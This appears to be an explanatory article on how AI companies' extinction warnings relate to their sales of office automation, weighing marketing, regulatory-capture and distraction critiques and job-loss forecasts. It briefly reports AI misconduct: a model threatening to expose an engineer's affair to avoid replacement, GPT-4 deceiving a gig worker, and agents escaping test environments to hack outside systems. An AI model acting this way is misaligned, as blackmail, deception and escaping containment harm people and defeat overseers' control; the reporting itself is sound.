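# AI companies' warnings of catastrophe and their promotion of office automation: the tension and how it has been received

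## What AI companies have said about catastrophe and about office jobs

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. Since 2015, several of the people who run these companies have said publicly that AI could cause enormous harm, up to human extinction. They also sell AI to businesses for office work, and some of them have predicted that it will take over much of that work within a few years. Some listeners take the warnings as a sales pitch and others as an honest forecast. Much of the dispute is about who said what and when, because the best-known claims have changed as people have repeated them.

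Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the collapse of institutions. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. White-collar work, or knowledge work, is office and professional work that deals mainly with information, such as law, accounting or programming. AI automates a task when it does the task in a person's place, and augments the person when it only helps. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

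The companies charge for their models by subscription or by the amount of text a model processes, and a good deal of that text is office work. Anthropic has pursued this work the most deliberately. Its co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emily Chang of Bloomberg in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that consumer apps reward "engagement, even addiction", while business customers want useful tools and a supplier they can trust for years. Two of the company's successes are Claude Code, which writes software, and Claude Cowork. Chang noted that soon after Cowork came out, $285 billion of market value was lost overnight as traders reconsidered what traditional software firms were worth. Amodei told her that Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

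### Statements about catastrophe

In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told a conference that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created with serious machine learning", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* calls the line ill-advised if Altman meant it as a joke, and it is too loose to count as a considered estimate. Altman has said similar things in more serious settings, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he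 told a podcast audience that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", and told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong".

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains why Anthropic exists, the company's founders wrote that they expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and added that "we aren't confident it will go well". They conceded that almost everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so".

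Two months later, in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, headed the list of signatories. Altman and Amodei also signed, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and later took charge of AI at Microsoft; and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer. The Decoder pointed out at the time that Meta was absent, as was Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist.

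Signing the statement committed people to little. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it as readily as someone who put it at one in five. Still, the heads of the three leading companies signed a statement that used the word "extinction" when milder words were available.

People usually cite Amodei for a numerical estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. In July 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported him as saying that things would probably go really well but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". By October he put the risk at 10–25%, this time describing an outcome "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). At an Axios event in September 2025,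 an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well.

Reporters have made Amodei's answer more definite than it was. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* turned the same answer into a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". Amodei's fullest wording describes a catastrophe for civilization, which includes extinction but also outcomes well short of it. CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, a second-hand account, says he was counting human misuse of AI as well as malfunction. If that is right, anyone who cites a 25% chance that machines will kill everybody has changed both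 the outcome and the cause. In the terms above, the figure is an estimate of catastrophic risk, and Amodei's estimate of existential risk must be no higher and may be much lower. Anthropic's share prospectus does, however, list the end of humanity as a risk factor, as Fortune reported in October 2026.

### Statements about jobs

OpenAI tied its purpose to human work in its Charter, published in April 2018, five years before the extinction statement. The Charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the Charter's release in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Economically valuable work is more or less everything employers pay for, so a company that reached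 AGI by this definition would own a system able to do most of the economy's work better than people. In the Charter, OpenAI gives no date for AGI and calls the timeline uncertain.

OpenAI has since used the phrase to promote its products. It reports that heavy ChatGPT users draw on seven times as much computing as typical users and can "produce more economically valuable work" as a result. This describes augmentation, in which people do more of such work with AI's help, whereas the Charter describes machines that outperform people at it. But in a 2023 profile in The Atlantic, Altman said that jobs were definitely going to go away, and he faulted colleagues who pretended that AI would only ever supplement workers.

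These statements include forecasts, warnings, goals and sales claims, which people on all sides tend to confuse. Someone who makes a forecast says what they expect to happen and, if the forecast is useful, by when, so events can show whether they were right. Someone who gives a warning hopes to prevent what they describe, so if it never happens, it can be hard to tell whether the warning was mistaken or people heeded it. A goal is what the speaker is trying to bring about, and even a sincere one can fail. The Charter's definition of AGI expresses a goal, because it describes what OpenAI wants to build without predicting that anyone will succeed. A sales claim is about what a product will do for a buyer, who can check it by trying the product.

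The interview that made the job forecast famous combined a forecast, an open warning and proposed remedies. In a May 2025 edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, headlined "A white-collar bloodbath", Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. (The American rate was then a little over 4%.) He was thinking chiefly of technology, finance, law and consulting. He hedged the forecast with "could", but he also said that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen" and that companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" it. His remedies included a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. He said this was "obviously" against his own economic interest. He compared AI to a train that nobody could stop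 but that could be steered ten degrees.

Earlier the same day, Amodei had been on stage promoting what Anthropic's models could do, including their ability to write code. When Anthropic released Claude 4 the week before, it also disclosed that in one test the model had threatened to reveal an affair by the engineer in charge after being given emails suggesting that a newer system was about to replace it.

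Amodei described "a very strange set of dynamics" in which his company tells people, "You should be worried about where the technology we're building is going." He replied to critics who say he is hyping his product that they should ask themselves what follows if the companies are right. The reporters wrote that he "acknowledges the contradiction", and that he thinks workers are a little better off if someone has managed to warn them. "Contradiction" is the reporters' word. In the quoted remarks, Amodei concedes that the position is odd, but not that the forecast and the sales pitch cannot both be true. They plainly can, because an agent that does an analyst's work well enough for a bank to want it also does it well enough to put the analyst out of work. That leaves the moral question of whether someone who believes the forecast should be selling the agent.

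At the time of the interview, Anthropic's data showed that customers used its models mainly for augmentation, but Amodei expected companies to tip towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less". He was forecasting a change in how firms use AI and did not claim that the job losses had already happened.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words that Amodei published on 26 January 2026, covers both jobs and catastrophe in one argument. It starts from what he calls powerful AI, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at once. He writes that such a system might be one to two years away, or considerably further. He then asks the reader to imagine 50 million people of that ability appearing somewhere in the world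 in about 2027, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and to think about it as a national security adviser would.

Such an adviser would have five worries. The country might have hostile aims of its own, terrorists might hire its people, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Fourth, even if it traded peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth. Fifth, the speed of change might destabilize societies in ways nobody has foreseen. Amodei discusses job loss on the assumption that the security dangers have gone away. He thinks a revolt of the machines is a real risk, but not inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He believes the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully".

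His argument about work begins with farming. At first machines made farm workers more productive at parts of the job. Then machines did some parts entirely, and people concentrated on what remained: if machines do 90% of a job, a worker who spends all day on the other 10% can turn out ten times as much. Eventually machines did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed, but the workers found jobs in factories and later in offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat, and gives four reasons:

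- AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did, so people have less time to adjust.
- It covers a wide range of mental abilities. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar talents, so a person whom AI displaces from one of them has no refuge in the others, and AI may also be good at whatever new jobs appear.
- It seems to be climbing from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top. It may therefore displace people of lower intellectual ability, which is harder to change than a trade.
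- Developers find its weak spots and train them away, often within months, which removes the leftover 10% on which workers used to fall back.

Amodei gives one to two years for AI "more capable than everyone" and one to five years for the disruption of half of entry-level office jobs. The second period is longer because he partly accepts the objection that companies adopt new tools slowly. He also grants that AI was probably not yet displacing workers when he wrote.

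The essay is less clear about whether it is making a prediction or a warning. Near the start, Amodei writes that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Yet he later recalls that in 2025 he "predicted" the loss of half the entry-level jobs, and in the next sentence he calls the same claim "this warning". A warning can describe a possible future without giving its probability, but a figure of 50% with a deadline is also a prediction, and readers are entitled to hold him to it. The deadline is somewhat unclear too. If the five years started with the Axios interview, they end in May 2030, but he repeated "1–5 years" in January 2026 without saying whether the count had begun again.

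He acknowledges that Anthropic's business depends on the job losses he fears. A company that buys AI can cut costs by doing the same work with fewer people, or it can do more with the people it has. He writes that Anthropic would like to steer customers towards the second, but that any competitive AI company "will have to serve some of both".

### How the claim changed as it spread

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column on the essay, kept Amodei's wording. But Fortune (2025) had already dropped the restriction to entry-level jobs, and Fortune (2026) dropped it again when it described his remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. Kahn (2026), the magazine's AI editor, kept the restriction in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* but used a stronger verb than Amodei had.

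| Where | What AI does | To which jobs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | "could wipe out" | half of entry-level white-collar jobs | one to five years |
| Fortune, August 2025 | "would wipe out" | half of all white-collar jobs | no date |
| Amodei, January 2026, main text | "could displace" | half of entry-level white-collar jobs | one to five years |
| Amodei, January 2026, footnote | "will disrupt" | half of entry-level white-collar jobs | one to five years |
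| Fortune, January 2026 | will "eliminate" | half of all white-collar jobs | within five years |
| Kahn, January 2026 | "will be eliminated" | half of entry-level white-collar jobs | one to five years |

The differences matter. Junior posts are only part of white-collar employment, so losing half of all white-collar jobs would be far worse than what Amodei forecast. "Disrupt" could mean only that the work changes. Even "wipe out" is the Axios reporters' paraphrase. But the press is not solely to blame, because Amodei's own essay uses both "could displace" and "will disrupt". In June 2026 he complained that people clip such remarks to three seconds, and described the figure as "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be".

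Suleyman, by then in charge of AI at Microsoft, gave the nearest date, predicting in early 2026 that white-collar work would be automated in about 18 months. Fortune's headline on the claim was about "all white-collar work", not only the work of junior staff. It is unclear from the headline whether AI will only be able to do the work by then or whether employers will actually have handed it over. Amodei thinks those two events may be several years apart.

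### Differences between the companies

Amodei is unusual among these executives in having put numbers on both disaster and job losses, which is one reason so much of the argument is about Anthropic. Altman's starkest remarks about the end of the world date from 2015 and 2023. He has often been more optimistic about work, as in a 2024 essay where he imagined a lamplighter of the past finding today's prosperity unimaginable. In April 2026, he wrote of "widespread flourishing" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), but added that it "is not guaranteed". Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes that the new text gives less prominence to AGI and more to present-day questions, including who holds power. That month, after an attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible", Gizmodo reported.

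Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has said he is optimistic even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Musk has put the chance of doom as high as 20%. Scher and colleagues say he keeps building AI because he believes others would build it without him.

Meta is the exception because it had not signed the extinction statement. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level software engineer, and that this would eventually reduce the need for people to write code. According to Amodei, LeCun held that AI has nothing that could give rise to dangerous impulses of its own. A critic may think Zuckerberg's forecast wrong or callous, but the charge of selling something one says might end the world does not apply to Meta.

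## The view that the warnings serve the companies' interests

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a "marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Leigh Phillips recounts both posts in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). The same month, Altman, Amodei and Musk joined calls to slow AI development, as Lennard (2026) reports in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Many commentators replied that these statements were marketing, or at least had the same effect.

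Critics who think the warnings serve the companies disagree about how. Some say that frightening claims help to sell AI, because anything so dangerous must also be powerful. Others say that frightened governments will write rules that hamper smaller rivals, or that talk of a future disaster keeps people from dealing with the harm AI does now. An executive could believe a warning and still benefit from it in any of these ways, so asking what each account predicts is more useful than guessing whether the speaker is sincere.

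### Danger as a selling point

The usual word for this is criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in 2021 and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). It describes critics, such as journalists and academics, who take a company's boasts at face value and spread them further by turning them into horror stories. When Vinsel discussed AI on a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the presenters admitted that their own site often did this. Seymour applies the word to people inside the industry, who produce both the boasts and the horror stories.

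Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, gives the most careful version of the argument. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. He extends this to office work: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He considers the warnings part of the pitch, "intentional or not", but accuses nobody of lying and allows that the risks may be real. The journalist Brian Merchant calls the practice "doom marketing" and, in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), lists its audience as investors, partners, consumers and the state.

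Some evidence suggests that companies tell these stories in a flattering way. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a well-known anecdote in which GPT-4 deceived a gig worker into solving one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI published the story in the model's system card, a document about its training and failures, but left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The omission makes the model seem more cunning and independent than it was. The article points out that companies publish system cards voluntarily, and suggests that a frightening one may be the best advertising available.

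But Serazio's inference from a model's potential for catastrophe to its usefulness for email is weak. A model can be dangerous because it is very skilled or because it disobeys instructions, and only the skill is worth paying for. A law firm told that a model may escape its developer's control has learned of a defect. The economics newsletter Noahpinion imagines a door-to-door salesman who gives a 2 to 25 percent chance that his microwave ovens will destroy the human race, and says the sensible response would be to call the FBI.

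If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would probably also use it in their advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes of empowerment and efficiency, with people using AI to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. Lennard, a critic of the companies, notes that AI stocks fell during the warnings in September. A few days of share prices prove little, but the fall counts against the view that the warnings attract investors.

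Warnings about job losses make much better advertising than warnings about extinction, because an employer who hears that AI will soon replace junior analysts has a reason to buy it. In April, Olson (2026) argued in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* that talk of extinction had become passé and that Altman and his peers had moved on to presenting AI as a job killer. "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch," she wrote. Her account fits the job forecasts better than the extinction warnings, which were back five months later.

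### GPT-2

People who doubt the warnings often go back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Amodei co-wrote while he worked at OpenAI, said that the company would release only a much smaller version for fear of malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam.

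Nothing on that list comes near extinction, and OpenAI was openly unsure of its decision. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also described the model's failings, such as a tendency to write about fires burning under water. OpenAI had no language model on sale at the time, so if the announcement was an advertisement, its audience was funders, the press and possible recruits. It ended by inviting people who were excited about such models to apply for a job.

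Critics objected to the publicity more than to the caution. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed.

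OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, but the next size down, which was already public, had scored 6.72, so withholding the largest model was achieving very little. By then, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, five other groups had built the full model themselves. In April 2026 Altman called the episode "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with teaching OpenAI to release its models step by step.

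So the fear proved unfounded for this model, at least during the nine months in which OpenAI looked for misuse. That can fairly be counted against Amodei when weighing his later warnings. But it is poor evidence of a sales trick, because a seller who wanted to exaggerate the product's power had little reason to mention the underwater fires.

### Claude Mythos

Seven years later, Amodei's own company did something similar. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, across critical infrastructure. It gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing so that members could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.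 *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public.

Altman called this fear-based marketing. He was not a neutral judge, since he runs Anthropic's closest rival and OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 on similar grounds, but he had a point. In this case, a warning about the model's danger is also a claim about its ability, because the skill that would help a criminal is the one customers pay for. Anthropic itself described the model's strength in security as a direct result of its ability to understand and modify complex software, which is the ability the company sells in Claude Code. The announcement listed prices of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also included $100 million in free usage, which can be read as a donation to public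 security or as a large free trial.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article comparing the announcement to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a sales tactic named in the 1970s. The comparison is inexact because the phrase originally referred to IBM's salespeople, who were said to make customers nervous about buying from a competitor, while Anthropic was making people nervous about its own product.

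Both sides can cite what happened next. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked that in under three months the company had gone from deeming no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The launch also brought improvements in knowledge work. A sceptic will say that the danger passed just as the product was ready. Anthropic says that it had built safeguards in the meantime, which stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. It limited Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards removed, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A company that had invented the danger would have had less reason to keep withholding the less restricted version.

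Better evidence of the models' hacking ability came from accidents. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Phillips recounts in Jacobin. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also reached outside networks during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. These disclosures embarrassed the companies, and Hugging Face, as an outside victim, could have contradicted OpenAI's account, so it is hard to maintain that the hacking ability was invented for marketing. Altman may well have been right that the April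 announcement was good marketing, but the danger it described was much more real than GPT-2's.

### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in pursuit of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to serve itself and burden its rivals. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, had said something similar in Paris that June. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025), Huang told reporters that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes "AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang added that Amodei also thinks AI is too expensive for anyone else to build, and that the talk of mass job losses gave Anthropic another reason to be "the only company building it".

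Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei called Huang's paraphrase of his views "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Huang quoted nothing to support the paraphrase in the reported remarks. But Amodei does hold a similar, weaker view. In the same interview, he said he left OpenAI because leaders need to be people whose "motivations are sincere", and that safety work under anyone else is "not going to work". Someone who thinks that will naturally prefer that some companies lead the field rather than others.

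If the capture charge is right, the companies that warn should be lobbying for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. California's Senate Bill 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on the largest models, provided a test in 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement the year before. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have bound Anthropic and spared most start-ups.

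OpenAI did the opposite of what the charge of regulatory capture predicts. Anthropic gave lukewarm support to a rule that would have mainly burdened it and its largest competitors, and has since argued for a national transparency standard that would also apply to it. Even a rule that treats all companies alike may favour large ones, because they can more easily afford lawyers and testers, so the effect depends largely on whether small developers are exempt. Amodei's proposed token tax is even harder to explain as regulatory capture.

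The charge is stronger on two other matters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot take it back or watch how people use it, so rules against misuse would burden that developer more than Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own servers. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei called the open-source debate a "red herring", arguing that nobody can read how a language model works even when it is public. That answers a claim about safety, but not the charge that the rules would put Anthropic's competitors at a disadvantage.

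Anthropic also supports strong export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. The controls hold back some of Anthropic's rivals and burden Anthropic very little. Nvidia loses customers because of them, so Huang has as much of a stake in the dispute as Amodei does. Anthropic defends the controls on national security grounds, which may be its real reason, but of all the rules it has backed, this one best fits the charge that its warnings serve its own interests.

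Critics disagree about what the companies want the fear to achieve. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, says that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies "get to write", at the expense of smaller and foreign competitors. The article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that the same fear keeps regulators away. Companies could conceivably want one outcome in Washington and the other in Brussels. But neither new rules nor their absence can be evidence of the strategy if both would count as proof of it.

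### Distraction from present harms

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making, compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He writes that American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of disputing the evidence that smoking was harmful. Other industries copied them. Nuclear companies, whose product really can cause a catastrophe, always played down the danger. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead describe enormous future dangers so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look small in comparison.

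Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. A 2021 European Commission document on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Some months after that, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they plotted together.

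The order of events does not show that the warnings weakened the law, and part of the law is evidence that they did not. The AI Act that the Union adopted in 2024 kept its rules on present uses such as hiring and policing. It also gained extra duties for the makers of the most capable general models, on the grounds that these models pose "systemic risk", so companies that had hoped to escape regulation by talking about catastrophe ended up with more obligations.

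Lennard declines to guess what the executives believe, but says that, whatever it is, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid answering for known harms. She finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating what AI can do is itself harmful because it encourages armies and hospitals to rely on systems that are not ready. His objection would apply equally to optimistic exaggerations of AI's abilities.

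Oddly, people who sell AI make this argument too. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. In June 2023 he called debates about extinction an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*). If talk of extinction shields AI companies from scrutiny, Gomez was criticizing something that helped his own firm.

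If the warnings worked as a distraction, people would worry less about present harms as they heard more about extinction. Survey experiments have not found this effect, and the events of September did not suggest it either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research, a result no AI company can have wanted. Merchant thinks the extinction story is false but expects it to strengthen the movement against the companies, because people already resent the data centres and the replacement of workers. The warnings may still take newspaper space and legislators' time away from deepfakes or surveillance, though this harm is smaller than the one the critics describe.

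### Who warns and who does not

Most of the largest technology companies do not warn of catastrophe, which is a problem for all three accounts. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Huang told a reporter that AI was no different from how microwaves work. These companies sell AI or the machinery behind it, and they have lobbyists and present-day scandals of their own. If talk of extinction attracted customers, won favorable laws or distracted the public, they would presumably have taken it up long ago. Pichai is a partial exception, and so is Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the extinction statement.

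A defender of the marketing account could answer that only a young company with little revenue, not a giant, has to promise investors something world-changing. That would explain Nadella but not Gomez, whose company is also a start-up that needs capital. It does not fit Altman's career very well either. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post, published months before OpenAI existed, in which he wrote that if humans are no longer the fittest species, "we may go away". In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a year old and OpenAI had a great deal to sell, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct.

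Many of the people who warn are not selling anything. Hinton and Bengio do not run frontier AI companies, and Coxon gave up a job at one. This weakens the financial explanation more than the others, since people can have motives besides money. Schneier on Security (2023) accepts that Hinton, Bengio and like-minded people "mean the words they use", but says that they seem deeply invested in the idea that their creations have no limits. A scientist might rather have invented something terrible than something mediocre. But the same could be said of anyone who warns about their own field, including virologists whose warnings proved correct.

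The marketing account is most popular on the left, but some writers there have begun to dispute it. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer call the habit of dismissing everything as hype "dangerously inadequate" at a time when AI is already affecting jobs and politics. Phillips grants in Jacobin that the industry has cried wolf before, over cryptocurrency and the metaverse, but points out that the wolf in the fable does eventually come. Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" on X, but wrote in Jacobin a few days later that he did not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger.

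A warning that serves a company's interests can still be true, so the motive is only a reason to ask for better evidence. Outsiders often can't get that evidence when the warning is made because, as Axios points out, the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later ones months ahead. The thousands of flaws that Mythos found could be checked once the software's owners had been told about them, but there is no similar way to check an estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe.

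## The view that both warnings are mistaken

Both warnings could be wrong, whatever the motives behind them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called both "complete nonsense". He said it about job losses in a remark quoted in the title of *People talk about AI reducing jobs — complete nonsense* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), and about the end of humanity in a July 2026 interview, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue the case more carefully. They think AI may change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades and with people in charge.

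A person can reject one warning and accept the other. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dismisses extinction as speculation but lists worker displacement among the harms already visible. Someone else could expect plenty of work and still fear a catastrophe.

### Huang against Amodei on jobs

In July 2025, Huang replied to Amodei's forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*. He said that some people would lose their jobs, but that there would be more jobs in total and AI would augment every job. He thinks history supports this, because people who can do more usually think of more to do. Amodei would be "absolutely correct", he said, if people had "no new ideas" and today's work were all that humanity would ever need, because higher productivity would then mean fewer workers. According to Axios, he and Amodei both expect AI that is smarter than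 humans soon, so they disagree about the economy more than about the technology.

Huang's example from history was farming, where mechanization did not leave everyone out of work. Jack Clark, replying for Anthropic, said that AI makers had an obligation to be open about its effects, but he did not address Huang's point about history. Six months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei took up the farming example and answered that this time AI may be able to do the new jobs too.

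Amodei and Huang are also talking about different periods, since Amodei's forecast covers one to five years and Huang imagined a worker looking back after ten. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *AI's Goldilocks Problem* that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told lawmakers that AI might replace a lot of jobs at first and lead to greater employment in the long run. If that happens, both men could be right, Amodei about 2028 and Huang about 2035.

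In July 2026 Huang restated his case by distinguishing tasks from jobs. He told an audience of start-up founders that a job has a purpose, which involves many tasks, and that AI can take over some of those tasks while the purpose remains. His example was radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, a remark he later admitted was too broad. The profession has grown since. Huang explains that hospitals had a long backlog of patients, so faster work on scans let them admit more people, and they needed more radiologists and nurses to treat them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*, adds that Amodei had by then walked back his prediction and that Altman no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse".

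The distinction is sound, but it does not determine how many people will have work. A hospital can still serve the purpose of radiology with half as many radiologists. In Huang's own example, radiologists stay employed mainly because there is a backlog of work, and not every profession has one.

### How far demand has to rise

Suppose clients in some city order 1,000 contract reviews a year. Each review takes a lawyer ten hours and, at $300 an hour, costs $3,000. The reviews take 10,000 hours in total, enough work for five lawyers at 2,000 hours a year each. Then AI does nine of the ten hours' work at negligible cost, and competition forces the firms to pass the whole saving on to clients. A review now takes a lawyer one hour and costs $300.

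If clients still want 1,000 reviews, there is work for only half a lawyer. To keep all five busy, clients must order 10,000 reviews, ten times as many as before. They would then spend $3 million a year, the same as at the old price. So when the price falls in proportion to the labour required, employment holds only if customers' total spending does not fall.

Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price by the elasticity of demand. If this elasticity is a constant *e*, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies the number of reviews by 10 to the power *e*. Each review needs only a tenth of the labour, so employment is multiplied by 10 to the power (*e* − 1).

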